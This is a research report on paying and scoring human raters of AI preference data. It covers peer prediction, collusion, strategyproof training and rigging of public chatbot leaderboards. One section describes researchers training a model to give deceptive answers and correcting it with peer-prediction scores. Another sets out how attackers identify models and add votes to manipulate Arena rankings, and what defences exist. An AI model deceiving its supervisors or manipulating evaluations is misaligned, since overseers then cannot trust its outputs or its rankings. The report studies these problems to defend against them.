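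If minority raters learn to vote with the majority, the data no longer shows that people disagree, though the buyer may see agreement rise and think the data has improved. The Bradley-Terry formula puts an answer 1.39 points ahead when 80% of raters prefer it, but when 100% appear to prefer it, training keeps widening the gap, and the model learns to give everyone what most people want.

A buyer could compare each rater only with people who have made similar choices, much as the Last.fm version compares friends. That would protect a rater who likes brief answers. But it would also group together raters who use the same shortcut, and they would agree with each other very well.

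### What a shared shortcut earns

Dasgupta and Ghosh model a careless judgment as a coin toss, and Chen and colleagues assume that a rater's report depends only on the rater's own preference. Neither assumption covers raters who all pick the longer answer, and their payment rules can reward this shortcut.

Suppose a buyer uses Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, shows the two answers in random order, and records each choice as left or right. Raters who always pick the longer answer agree on every pair. Each of them clicks left half the time, so their expected agreement is 50% and they earn 0.5 per pair. Careful raters who agree on 70% of pairs earn 0.2. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, judgments based on length never form a cycle. Ann earns 2 points when C's length falls between those of A and B, which happens a third of the time, and zero otherwise. She averages 0.67, compared with 0.4 for honest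 raters in the earlier example.

The buyer can fix this for any shortcut they can name. If the buyer records choices as "longer" or "shorter" instead of left or right, raters who always pick the longer answer have an expected agreement of 100% and earn nothing. But those raters could switch to picking the answer with more headings.

Peer comparison also pays raters more if they paste every pair into the same chatbot than if they judge the pairs themselves. To prevent this, the buyer can give the same pairs to the chatbot and pay only for agreement between raters that the chatbot's choices don't explain.

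In another invented example, two careful raters agree with each other on 70% of pairs, and each agrees with the chatbot on 75%. Among the pairs on which the chatbot chose the left-hand answer, each careful rater also chooses left on 75%, so their expected agreement is 0.75² + 0.25², or 62.5%. They actually agree on 70% of these pairs and earn the difference, 0.075. Two raters who copy the chatbot always choose left on these pairs, so their expected and actual agreement are both 100% and they earn nothing.

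This correction cuts the careful raters' reward from 0.2 to 0.075, because the buyer no longer pays for opinions that people and the chatbot share, and these may be most of the good judgments. A smaller reward is also harder to tell from luck. The correction works only if the buyer guesses which chatbot the raters are using, or at least tries one that makes similar choices.

### Players who learned to stop telling the truth

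Few experiments have paid people under these rules. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the largest test of whether people settle into uninformative answers, reported in *Trick or Treat*. (This is a different Gao from the one who trained models on flipped labels.) They recruited about 2,000 people on Mechanical Turk to play a Halloween game in which a group of children visits one of two houses. Both houses give out M&M's and gummy bears, but M&M's make up 20% of the sweets at one and 70% at the other. Each child secretly receives a sweet, tells a clown which kind it was, and earns money according to what all the children say.

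Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk, but after each round they saw a summary of what the others had claimed. Each player received $1 plus their average winnings per round. Gao and colleagues tested four sets of payments using a later version of Miller and colleagues' method, all designed so that honesty was an equilibrium. They estimated each player's strategy from the sequence of sweets and claims.

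| Payments | Expected pay per round if all are honest | Games that ended in coordinated, uninformative claims | Games that ended with everyone honest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most for all claiming M&M's | $0.91 | About 46% on M&M's | About 5% or fewer |
| Equal for all claiming either sweet | $0.98 | 36% on gummy bears | Under 4% |
| No equilibrium in which all make the same claim | $0.90 | Under 5% | None |
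| Very little for all making the same claim | $0.50 | Under 2% | None |

With the first set of payments, a third of the players claimed M&M's throughout the game, and another third switched to doing so partway through. When both sweets paid the same, groups tended to settle on gummy bears, which were slightly more common, and players said afterwards that they had done this on purpose. Raters who know that the longer answer usually wins could coordinate on it in the same way, without communicating.

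The two four-player versions made it hard or unprofitable for everyone to claim the same sweet, and few groups managed to coordinate. But only 20% of players in one version and 16% in the other told the truth throughout, and many seemed to answer more or less at random. Removing the reward for blind agreement, as Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule and Chen and colleagues' rule do, may therefore not be enough to produce honest answers.

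In a fifth version, each player earned a flat 90 cents a round whatever they said, and two-thirds of players told the truth in every round. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction can do harm when answering honestly takes no more effort than answering strategically.

This condition matters for preference data. The players already knew which sweet they had, so telling the truth took one click, whereas a rater has to read two answers to find out which is better. Flat pay gives a rater no reason to do that reading. The instructions also told players that they could claim either sweet, and the same people met round after round. A buyer can make silent coordination harder by keeping raters from seeing each other's answers and changing who is compared with whom. Pay was also not the only difference between the groups, because the players on flat pay were alone and saw nobody else's claims.

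### When peer scoring seemed to help

Prelec's truth serum has done better in surveys. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes several studies in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were invented. The scoring heavily penalized people who claimed to know them, and paying people by score made them more truthful. Gao and colleagues also describe a survey by John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012), in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the truth serum was used.

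In these studies, people answered questions about things they already knew, such as their own past behaviour. The results show that the method can discourage bluffing, but not that it makes people read more carefully.

The experiment by Shaw, Horton and Chen is closer to rating work, because workers examined a website and answered questions about it. Of the 14 incentive schemes, the ones that improved accuracy combined money with a prompt to think about how other workers would answer. One described the truth serum to workers, and another threatened to penalize those who disagreed with the rest.

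In theory, these two schemes should have opposite effects on someone with an unusual opinion, because only the penalty rewards conformity. Both helped, which suggests that the formula mattered less than the prompt, which may have made workers look again before answering. The questions also had right answers, so agreeing with careful colleagues was much the same as being accurate, which isn't true for matters of taste.

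### Do raters understand how they are paid?

The theory assumes that raters choose whatever earns the most on average, so they have to know what that is. Gao and colleagues needed an 11-page illustrated tutorial and a quiz to explain a simple payment table, and 79% of those who tried the quiz passed within three attempts. The truth serum's logarithms would be harder to explain, and so would a payment that depends on two strangers who judged different pairs.

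Raters could learn from experience instead, but the payments are noisy. Under Chen and colleagues' rule, a rater who earns 0.4 points on average would need about 50 judgments before that average was clearly different from zero. At the 0.14 points found for sushi, the rater would need about 400. Well before then, raters who get frequent feedback might draw the wrong lesson from a run of bad luck.

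The practical solution is for the buyer to tell raters that honest, careful answers earn the most and to leave the formula in an appendix. Miller and colleagues expected something like this, since raters in their scheme only need to trust the buyer. But raters who trust the buyer would probably respond the same way to a much simpler scheme. If the claim is false for some raters, as it would be for those who like brief answers, the buyer is also misleading them about their pay.

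### Scoring language models instead of people

Language models don't need to understand a payment rule, because training can adjust them towards whatever scores well. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, used peer prediction to judge models' answers without any human raters. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, which can be much smaller, estimates how likely another model's answer is, first without and then with the help of the answer being scored:

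score = ln P(other answer, given this answer) − ln P(other answer)

An answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or 0.41, if reading it raises the estimated probability of another model's answer from 20% to 30%. The idea is that an honest, informative answer helps predict what others will say, including their mistakes, while a misleading one doesn't.

Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers. They then collected 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers and used DPO to train the model towards the high-scoring ones. This restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, even though the model that calculated the scores had only 135 million parameters. It worked better than asking a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. In separate tests, direct judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their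 size, but peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times larger.

These results don't carry over to matters of taste. The questions came from mathematics, science, law and other subjects, and had answers the researchers could check. Three of the four models in the training experiment had no instruction to deceive. Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty can survive differences in what the models believe, as long as there are enough models and their beliefs vary. But their theorems cover only a model that deceives on its own, and the researchers call collusion between models a challenging problem that needs more research.

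## When do raters vote strategically or collude?

Raters vote strategically when they report preferences they don't hold, either to earn more or to change what the model does. They collude when they coordinate their answers. Peer scoring assumes that raters work alone and care only about their pay, but some may care more about what the model learns, and some may know each other.

A rater who wants more money reports whatever pays best and doesn't care which answer wins. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites research on Mechanical Turk workers who lied about their background, experience or devices to get into better-paid tasks. A rater who wants to steer the model may instead read every pair closely, pass every gold question, and misreport only on the topic they care about. Paying this rater to be careful doesn't prevent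 the misreporting, because they are already careful.

### Who would want to steer a model?

Contractors have the best access to preference data but usually little motive to manipulate it. If 40 contractors share the work equally, each supplies 2.5% of the judgments and can shift the overall vote by at most 2.5 percentage points. Anthropic's 20 or so most active raters each supplied about 4% of its early data. Reinforcement learning can magnify a small bias, and a contractor may have far more influence over a specialised topic that few others judge. But most contractors have little to gain from a slightly different chatbot, and they could lose their jobs. Ideology is the most likely reason to manipulate the data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes it among the ways raters can distort feedback, but cites no case of a contractor distorting feedback for ideological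 reasons.

A single vote by a member of the public has even less influence, but anyone can join a public voting site, and a campaign could bring in thousands of voters.

Companies whose models appear in public rankings have the clearest motive to manipulate votes, because a high rank brings publicity, users and investment (Fleisig, Baumann et al., 2026, *Leaderboard Hacking*). *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) accuses a handful of leading laboratories of gaming their scores on Arena. Its main complaints are about private testing before release, unequal access to data and the quiet removal of models, not fake votes. The extent of these problems is still debated.

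### Averages reward exaggeration

Suppose three raters can decide how formal a model should be, on a scale from −1 (very casual) to 1 (very formal). They want 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If the buyer takes the average of honest reports, the model ends up at 0.5. The first rater can do better by reporting −0.7:

(−0.7 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.2

This is exactly what the first rater wants. But the others can exaggerate too. If all three keep adjusting their reports, they settle at −1, 1 and 1, with an average of 0.33. The outcome isn't terrible, but the data misleadingly shows two raters who want the most formal model possible and one who wants the most casual, when all three wanted something moderately or very formal.

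Now suppose the buyer takes the median, the middle report, which is 0.4 if everyone is honest. If the first rater reports −0.7, the median is still 0.4. They can change it only by reporting more than 0.4, which moves it further from the 0.2 they want. Similarly, the third rater can only lower the median, away from their own view, and the second already has what they want. The median is therefore strategyproof in this example, meaning that no rater can gain by misreporting. However, it ignores how far the third rater is from the middle.

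Raters who choose between two answers don't report numbers, but they can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than they otherwise would. A rater who prefers the casual answer 60% of the time can pick it every time. A reward model then learns a wider gap than the 0.41 points that a 60% preference implies. This rater will also do unusually well when the buyer repeats questions to check for consistency.

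*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) argues that this extra room for manipulation is small when raters are decisive. Someone who already picks the casual answer every time can't exaggerate that preference any further. But the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that many preferences are weaker than that.

### One dishonest rater

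*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two training methods designed for raters who disagree are not strategyproof. One of its examples has two raters and two possible answers. For illustration, the first rater might care only about brevity and the second only about warmth.

| Answer | Brevity | Warmth | Total value to both raters |
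| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

A method that maximizes total benefit picks A. The first rater then pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, so A appears to be worth 0 to them instead of 0.5. A's apparent total falls to 0.5, and the method picks B. The first rater's real benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0. The same lie can also work against a method that maximizes the least satisfied rater's benefit.

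Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost worthless. In their example, one answer has a trait that matters to nobody, along with a little of what the dishonest rater wants. That rater claims to care enormously about the trait, so the method picks this answer and the other raters get nothing they want.

The example works only if everyone else's preferences are weak. With 100 other raters, each one's preference is only a hundredth as strong as the one the dishonest rater claims. A buyer who pools all judgments into one reward model and weights them equally makes such a claim much harder, because the rater can't make a judgment count for more than anyone else's. The danger is greater for methods that estimate the strength of each person's preferences separately.

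### What it costs to rule out lying

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method a buyer adopts can end up with as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare, which is the average benefit to the raters.

The proof treats training as an election. Suppose a prompt has several possible answers, and each rater values their favourite at 1, their second choice at just under 1 and the rest at almost nothing. A training method that picks an answer based on the raters' reports is then a voting rule. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a voting rule that never rewards lying must either be a dictatorship, which always picks one particular voter's favourite, or be limited to the same one or two answers.

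A dictatorship can do badly when the dictator's favourite answer is worthless to the other raters and the dictator's second choice is their favourite. The rule then picks an answer with a total value of about 1, although the second choice has a total of almost k. A rule limited to two fixed answers can do even worse, because every rater might dislike both.

Choosing the dictator at random doesn't solve the problem. If ten raters have ten different favourites but share a second choice, a random dictator will pick a favourite that pleases one rater, even though the second choice would please all ten almost as much as their own favourites.

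With 40 raters, the theorem allows a strategyproof method to achieve as little as 2.5% of the best possible welfare. Results on ordinary preference data are unlikely to be nearly this bad, because people agree about many comparisons, and if they all have the same favourite, a dictator will pick it. The theorem shows only that no strategyproof method can guarantee good results for every possible set of raters.

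### A method based on the median

To get around this limit, Kleine Buening and colleagues make extra assumptions and use the median. Their method has three steps:

1. Use each rater's judgments to estimate how much that rater values each of d traits, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median across raters for each trait separately.
3. Choose the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.

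If the buyer knew each rater's values exactly, every rater would do best by answering honestly. Because the buyer only has estimates, raters may still gain a little by lying. The most they can gain is proportional to √(d/n), where n is the number of judgments per rater, so collecting four times as many judgments halves it. Raters who only exaggerate what they want don't harm the final result.

The method's shortfall from the best possible welfare is at most roughly

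√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

leaving out constants and a factor for how well the judgments cover the best behaviour. Adding raters reduces the first term but increases the second. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many judgments to keep the second term from growing, which means eight times as many judgments in total. This is an upper limit, and a real project might need far fewer.

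The assumptions are hard to meet. The buyer must know the relevant traits in advance, and a rater's overall preference must be a weighted sum of them. Each rater must judge a wide enough range of behaviour. The model must also be able to change each trait without affecting the others, which is difficult because more detailed answers are usually longer and more cautious answers are often less helpful.

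The method also depends on the median approaching the average as the number of raters grows, which may not happen when preferences are lopsided. If 60% of raters want slightly less humour and 40% want much more, the median preference is for less humour however many raters there are, even though more humour would do more good overall. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test the method on real or simulated raters.

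### Charging raters for their influence

A buyer can change what raters gain by lying instead of changing how it combines their judgments. The best-known approach is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which charges people for the harm their reports do to others.

In the example of brevity and warmth, the second rater alone would have chosen A and received 0.5. The first rater's lie changes the choice to B, so the second rater loses that 0.5 and the first rater must pay it. This leaves the first rater with 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25. An honest first rater gets 0.5 from A and pays nothing, so lying no longer benefits the first rater.

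The classical VCG mechanism asks people to report everything they value and how much, which is far more than they reveal by choosing between two answers. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) adapts the idea to comparisons, but for dividing up resources, not for training language models. A buyer of preference data would also have to put a money value on how much a contractor cares about a chatbot's tone, then deduct money from contractors whose honest judgments changed the result, and few people would accept a job on those terms.

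### Giving accurate raters more weight

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, avoid payments by changing how much each rater counts. Raters state the probability that people will prefer answer A. The developer then releases the model, learns which answer customers really preferred, and updates the rater's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

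The error is the difference between the stated probability and the result, which is 1 if customers preferred A and 0 if they didn't. α sets how quickly the weights change.

Suppose a rater thinks A has a 70% chance. If they report 70%, their expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If they exaggerate and report 100%, their expected squared error is 0.30. With α at 0.5, the honest rater keeps 89.5% of their weight on average and the exaggerator keeps 85%. After ten such rounds, the honest rater has about 1.7 times as much weight as the exaggerator.

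Hao and Duan prove that honesty is the best strategy under this rule, and that the developer's average accuracy approaches that of the best rater. With simple averaging, the developer doesn't reach this accuracy because they never learn which raters to trust. The median isn't strategyproof in their model either, because raters want influence for its own sake and so try to guess what the middle report will be. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead assume that raters care about how the AI behaves, so being in the middle has no value in itself. The median therefore protects against raters who want to steer the AI, but not against raters who want their own report to count.

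Weighting raters by accuracy has the opposite weakness. A rater who wants to steer the model could answer honestly for months, build up weight on ordinary questions, and then use it on the one topic they care about.

The rule also depends on learning the right answer later. In their 2026 follow-up, Hao and Duan consider traffic reports, which road sensors can eventually confirm, and say that ordinary Mechanical Turk tasks have no such check. Judgments of taste also lack one, unless the developer treats customers' later choices as the truth. Hao and Duan's 2024 test used randomly generated preferences instead of real raters.

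### How many votes does it take to rig a ranking?

Public model rankings provide the most detailed evidence on strategic voting, because researchers can download real votes and add fake ones to their copy. On Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one before the site reveals their names. The site combines the votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use.

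The first step in rigging the ranking is to work out which model wrote which answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained a simple program on the words that models use, and it could recognise a chosen model more than 95% of the time. A company could recognise its own model even more easily by searching its records for the answer.

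In simulated attacks, moving a highly ranked model up or down by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. But the attackers had to wait for their chosen model to appear, which happened in fewer than 2% of comparisons, so moving a model from fifth to fourth place took 322 votes and about 18,000 prompts.

Attackers can also use comparisons that don't include their model. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed that a vote between two models can help a third, because the ranking formula links all the scores. If model A is just behind model B, a vote for C over B lowers B's score and may put A ahead. With 20,000 votes, this approach raised models by about ten places, compared with about four when attackers voted only on their own model. *InterPol* (2026) similarly found that moving a model from fifth to first place took 45,800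 prompts when attackers voted only for that model, but 22,200 when they also voted against higher-ranked rivals.

The table gives results from several simulations. They used different data and attacks, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

| Simulation | Votes in the original data | Votes added | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 322 | Fifth to fourth place |
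| Huang and colleagues | About 1.7 million | 3,127 | Fifth to first place |
| Min and colleagues | More than 1.5 million | 20,000 | About ten places up |
| Fleisig and colleagues | About 100,000 | Under 2,000 | Two or three places up |

In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) found that adding nine well-chosen votes to 57,477 changed the top model, mostly because the top two models were almost tied. When they required the new order to be clear of the margin of error, changing a ranking took about 13 times as many alterations on average. In three other collections of votes on AI models, adding as many as 5% more votes never changed the leader.

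Large rankings are harder to rig. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. Arena's main text ranking has more than 5 million votes, so a gain that takes 2,000 votes in the study's data might take 100,000 in Arena's ranking. Smaller rankings, such as those for coding and search, are easier to rig.

Careless voters can do similar damage. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) found that if either apathetic or hostile voters cast 10% of votes, models can move by up to five places in the rankings.

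### Steering with honest votes

Voters can also change a ranking by choosing their prompts, even if they vote honestly. Fleisig and colleagues simulated honest voters who wrote all their prompts in a language that suited one model. With at most 10,000 such votes, Hungarian prompts raised one model from 33rd to 18th place, and Croatian prompts raised another from 38th to 23rd.

The same thing could happen in preference data when raters write their own prompts, as Anthropic's did. A rater who wants a model to be blunt about politics could keep raising political topics and vote sincerely on them. Gold questions and consistency checks wouldn't detect this, and a strategyproof training method wouldn't prevent it, because every judgment is honest. A buyer can limit the effect by assigning topics or giving each topic a fixed weight in training.

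### Defences against vote rigging

Huang and colleagues estimated that an attack would cost about $440 if Arena had no defences, which is the price of building the program that recognises models. Arena already had bot protection and limits on use, and it worked with the researchers to add logins and further checks. Limits on each account are particularly effective because attackers need so many prompts. If an account could enter 50 prompts a day, the 18,000 prompts in the earlier example would take 360 accounts one day, or one account almost a year.

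Rejecting repeated prompts would also make an attack much more expensive, because attackers would have to train a new program for each prompt. At about $2.20 per program, covering 18,000 prompts would cost nearly $40,000. Companies that can recognise their own models by other means would avoid this cost.

Software that looks for unusual voters is less reliable. It catches people who vote at random when the model they are promoting is absent, but attackers can avoid detection by voting for the higher-ranked model in those comparisons. Huang and colleagues found that publishing slightly altered scores helps catch attackers who do this, but makes the published ranking less accurate. In Min and colleagues' tests, attackers who voted normally a fifth of the time reduced the detection rate to 20% and lost less than 15% of their gain. Discarding the most surprising votes cut the attackers' gain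 from about ten places in the ranking to six or seven, but would also remove some honest votes.

These were all simulations. When Huang and colleagues published their results in January 2025, Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. A successful attack would be hard to notice, however. Huang and colleagues concede that no defence will stop someone with enough money to hire many real people to vote.

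### Pooling the answers to gold questions

Paid raters have a simpler reason to coordinate, which is to earn a bonus without doing the work. Liu and colleagues warn that gold questions are vulnerable to collusion, citing a 2018 paper by Checco and colleagues. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* explains that if a buyer has only a few gold questions, the same ones come up repeatedly and workers flag them.

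In a hypothetical example, a buyer has 50 gold questions and puts ten of them, chosen at random, into every batch of 100 judgments. Each ordinary pair appears only once, so if two raters compare batches, any pair that appears in both must be a gold question. Ten raters who pool one batch each will identify 31 of the 50 gold questions on average, and 20 raters about 47. With 500 gold questions, ten raters would find only about eight.

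Once raters can recognise the gold questions, they can judge those carefully, guess on the rest and still collect the bonus, even if they don't share the answers.

A buyer can replace gold questions often, but good ones are expensive. A cheaper defence is to give many of the ordinary pairs to more than one rater, so that raters can't identify gold questions by checking which pairs are repeated.

### Which payment rules reward coordination?

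| Way of paying | What raters can gain by coordinating |
| --- | --- |
| Fixed price per judgment | Tips on avoiding checks, but no extra pay for matching answers |
| Hourly wage | An easier pace, if nobody works fast enough to make the others look slow |
| Bonus for gold questions | The bonus, with care on only a few items |
| Pay for agreement | Full pay for following any shared rule |
| Pay for agreement beyond chance | More than careful raters earn, if the shared rule varies from pair to pair |
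| Prize for the best raters | The same prizes for less work, as long as nobody breaks the agreement |

Per-judgment pay gives raters little reason to collude because no rater's pay depends on anyone else's answers. Paying for quality can discourage careless ratings, but it gives raters a reason to collude if quality is measured by how often they agree with each other.

Peer prediction can discourage raters from all giving the same answer blindly, but it is harder to stop them from coordinating through a secret code. Suppose raters agree to click left when the prompt has an even number of words and right when it has an odd number. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, they earn 0.5 per pair, as much as if they all picked the longer answer. The buyer could adjust for answer length but can't correct for a code they don't know about.

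*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (2014) describes payments designed to resist collusion when reports have two possible values. These payments would fit a simple choice between A and B. The paper leaves finer scales as an open problem, so it doesn't cover raters who also mark how strong their preference is.

*Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) proposes that a trusted supervisor check some of the work at random. Colluders can't bring the supervisor into their agreement, so sticking to it becomes risky. To save the supervisor's time, the scheme arranges workers in layers, with the supervisor checking the top layer and each layer checking the one below. The scheme works better for tasks with a right answer than for close calls, where an honest rater may well disagree with the supervisor.

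### Random partners and separate accounts

If the buyer chooses at random whose answers to compare, colluders in a small group will rarely be paired with each other. With ten colluders among 500 raters, a colluder's partner is another colluder less than 2% of the time. Using the secret code then earns about 0.009 per pair on average, far less than careful work. It pays better only once the colluders control about 29% of the accounts, or a smaller share if careful reading takes a lot of effort.

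However, the calculation counts accounts rather than people, so one person with 150 of the 500 accounts would pass the threshold without persuading anyone. Random assignment therefore works only if the buyer can keep people from holding many accounts. It also doesn't stop raters from comparing gold questions in a group chat.

Checking identities at sign-up makes extra accounts harder to get, but an approved rater can still lend an account to a friend or sell it, as Kennedy and colleagues suspected some Americans on Mechanical Turk had done. The data buyer then has test results and a work history for one person and judgments from another. To catch such transfers, the data buyer would have to check identities again during the work, which inconveniences honest raters and raises privacy concerns.

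### Can a buyer detect collusion?

*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey, describes several ways of detecting colluders. Some researchers look for patterns in workers' past performance, others plant items with known answers, and others estimate which workers are likely to collude and avoid putting them together. The survey suggests that analysing networks of workers is less useful on marketplaces where workers don't communicate. But workers often do communicate. Mao and colleagues found that their workers began comparing pay on forums.

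High agreement is weak evidence of collusion in preference data, because honest people with similar tastes also agree. Shared mistakes are stronger evidence. Two raters who each get 10% of the gold questions wrong will both be wrong on about 1% if they work independently, but on 10% if one copies the other. Raters who use the same shortcut or the same chatbot will produce a similar pattern, so shared mistakes don't prove collusion, but in either case the buyer isn't getting two independent judgments.

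Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how often raters of preference data collude, trade accounts or deliberately steer a model. Laboratories and data companies could search their own records for mistakes that raters share, but they have little reason to publish what they find. On platforms that reward the public for voting, people can also buy votes.

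## What do credits, bounties and tips add to or take from feedback?

Yupp, a website that opened on June 13, 2025, paid the public to choose between chatbots' answers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025), the money came from investors led by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Yupp announced it was closing less than ten months after it opened. Arena, a site that doesn't pay its voters, is still growing. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two sites' votes, but what each site offered voters gives some idea of who it attracted and what they typed.

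### What a vote on Yupp was worth

A Yupp user typed a prompt, saw answers from two models side by side, picked one and gave reasons, such as clarity or factual accuracy. A digital scratch card then revealed a reward, usually between 0 and 250 credits. Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt* reports that 1,000 credits were worth $1 and that users could withdraw at most $10 a day and $50 a month. Christopher's *Yupp* (2025) says that prompts normally cost 50 credits each and that users needed 6,000 credits to cash out.

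The odds on the cards were not public, but if every number from 0 to 250 was equally likely, the average card paid 125 credits, or 75 after the cost of the prompt. That is 7.5 cents per judgment, close to the 8 cents that Mechanical Turk workers earned in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*.

The Tom's Guide reviewer made $6 in about half an hour but put the usual return at $1 to $5 an hour. A joining bonus probably explains the difference. The reviewer for PaidFromSurveys' *Yupp.ai Review* received 5,000 credits, or $5, for signing up. If the Tom's Guide reviewer got the same bonus, they earned about $1 from comparing answers in that half hour. Cashing out could also be difficult. PaidFromSurveys' reviewer reached the minimum, but Yupp listed the payout as temporarily unavailable, and one payout method offered only 20 cents per 1,000 credits.

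Yupp promised more credits for better feedback, which could have given users a reason to be careful, but it's unclear how Yupp measured feedback quality. The Tom's Guide reviewer noticed that selecting more feedback options earned more credits, and a user can select options without reading the answers.

The scratch cards also made it hard for users to learn which kinds of feedback earned more credits. Suppose careful feedback earned 20 credits more than careless feedback on average. If the cards varied evenly between 0 and 250 credits, a user would need to try each approach about 100 times before the difference could be distinguished from chance. This made the system harder to game, but it also made any reward for careful feedback harder to notice.

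Some of the easiest money on Yupp came from referrals. A user who invited a friend could earn 5,000 credits once the friend had entered a prompt and given feedback, about as much as the user would earn from 67 comparisons at 75 credits each. Both this bonus and the monthly withdrawal limit, which applied to each account separately, gave users a reason to open extra accounts. Not everyone had access to the referral scheme, and no public figures show how many people opened extra accounts.

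a16z crypto's *Investing in Yupp* claims that "no one can manipulate the rewards or results" because Yupp recorded its data on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. A blockchain can help show that nobody changed a vote after it was cast, but not that the voter read the answers or that two accounts belong to different people.

Yupp's founder, Pankaj Gupta, accepted that one user's feedback might be unreliable, but argued that data from millions of users would produce a powerful signal. Having more users reduces the effect of random mistakes, but not of shortcuts that many users share.

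### Why Yupp closed

Yupp announced its closure on March 31, 2026, and Telecomlive's *A16z-backed Yupp AI shuts down operations; here is why* said the site would stay open until April 15 so that users could download their data. By then it had more than 1.3 million users and several AI laboratories as paying customers. Nico writes in *Paid to use AI* that Yupp was collecting millions of preference signals a month.

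Gupta wrote that the product hadn't found enough demand. Infinity Compliance quotes him as saying the main reason was the industry's move from models that answer questions to agents, which use tools to carry out tasks. Nico gives two more reasons: laboratories were paying experts instead of the general public, and most users tire of comparing answers and want one system that works.

None of these reasons concerns the quality of the votes, though a company returning money to its investors has little reason to mention it. The move to agents can't be the whole explanation, because Arena faced the same change. In 2026, Arena announced that it had reached annualized revenue of $100 million in eight months, with more than 10 million monthly users. Some buyers evidently still wanted the public's opinions, which Arena could collect without paying for them.

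Yupp's failure is therefore poor evidence that paying for votes makes them worse. Testing that would require data on accuracy, consistency or fraud among its users, and no one, including Yupp, seems to have published any.

### Voting for access to models

Arena attracts voters by letting them use leading models for free. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they left the prompt box empty because people would be more willing to take part if they could ask whatever they liked. When it was called LMArena, the site also appealed to voters' wish to have influence by telling them that their preferences had already changed how laboratories trained models and which ones they released.

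Arena doesn't pay for votes, and users who come for the answers can leave without voting. It reports more than 700 million conversations but only about 82 million votes, or one for every eight or nine conversations. Some of those conversations involved a single model, so there was nothing to vote on, but many people presumably read two answers and left without choosing. On Yupp, a user who left without giving feedback lost the credits. People with no opinion are probably less likely to vote when unpaid, so paid voting collects more choices from them.

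But unpaid voters aren't typical chatbot users. Chiang and colleagues saw votes jump when they added new models or updated the ranking, which suggests that many voters were enthusiasts following the competition between AI companies. About 77% of the conversations were in English. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a similar voting site run by the French government, warns that the site's ranking depends on who chooses to take part and what they ask.

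Arena also gets far too few votes from each user to measure anyone's consistency. By January 2024, it had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average. Chiang and colleagues instead compared each new visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models, to find visitors whose choices were very unusual. This can catch someone who keeps voting for weak models, but not an ordinary person who isn't paying attention.

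Yupp attracted a different crowd from Arena. PaidFromSurveys, which reviews ways to earn money from online surveys, noted that people could join Yupp from anywhere, so a few dollars a day could be attractive where wages are low. One day after the launch, an anonymous writer published *The Ultimate Guide to Contributing Value to Yupp.ai* (2025) for "degens", slang for people who chase speculative profits in cryptocurrency. It advised them to give rich, consistent feedback and avoid mindless repetition. Readers who followed this advice may have been more careful than a casual visitor to Arena, or may only have appeared so.

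Pay may also change the prompts. An Arena visitor might paste in a broken program because they need it fixed, and will find out whether the answer works. A Yupp user who wants credits needs a prompt that is quick to write and judge, and Yupp offered ready-made suggestions. Tom's Guide advised readers to try coding, image generation and logic puzzles because they seemed to pay better. These subjects are useful for testing models, but someone who asks for code only to earn credits has less reason to run it. Nobody has published a comparison of the prompts on the two sites, so this difference is a guess.

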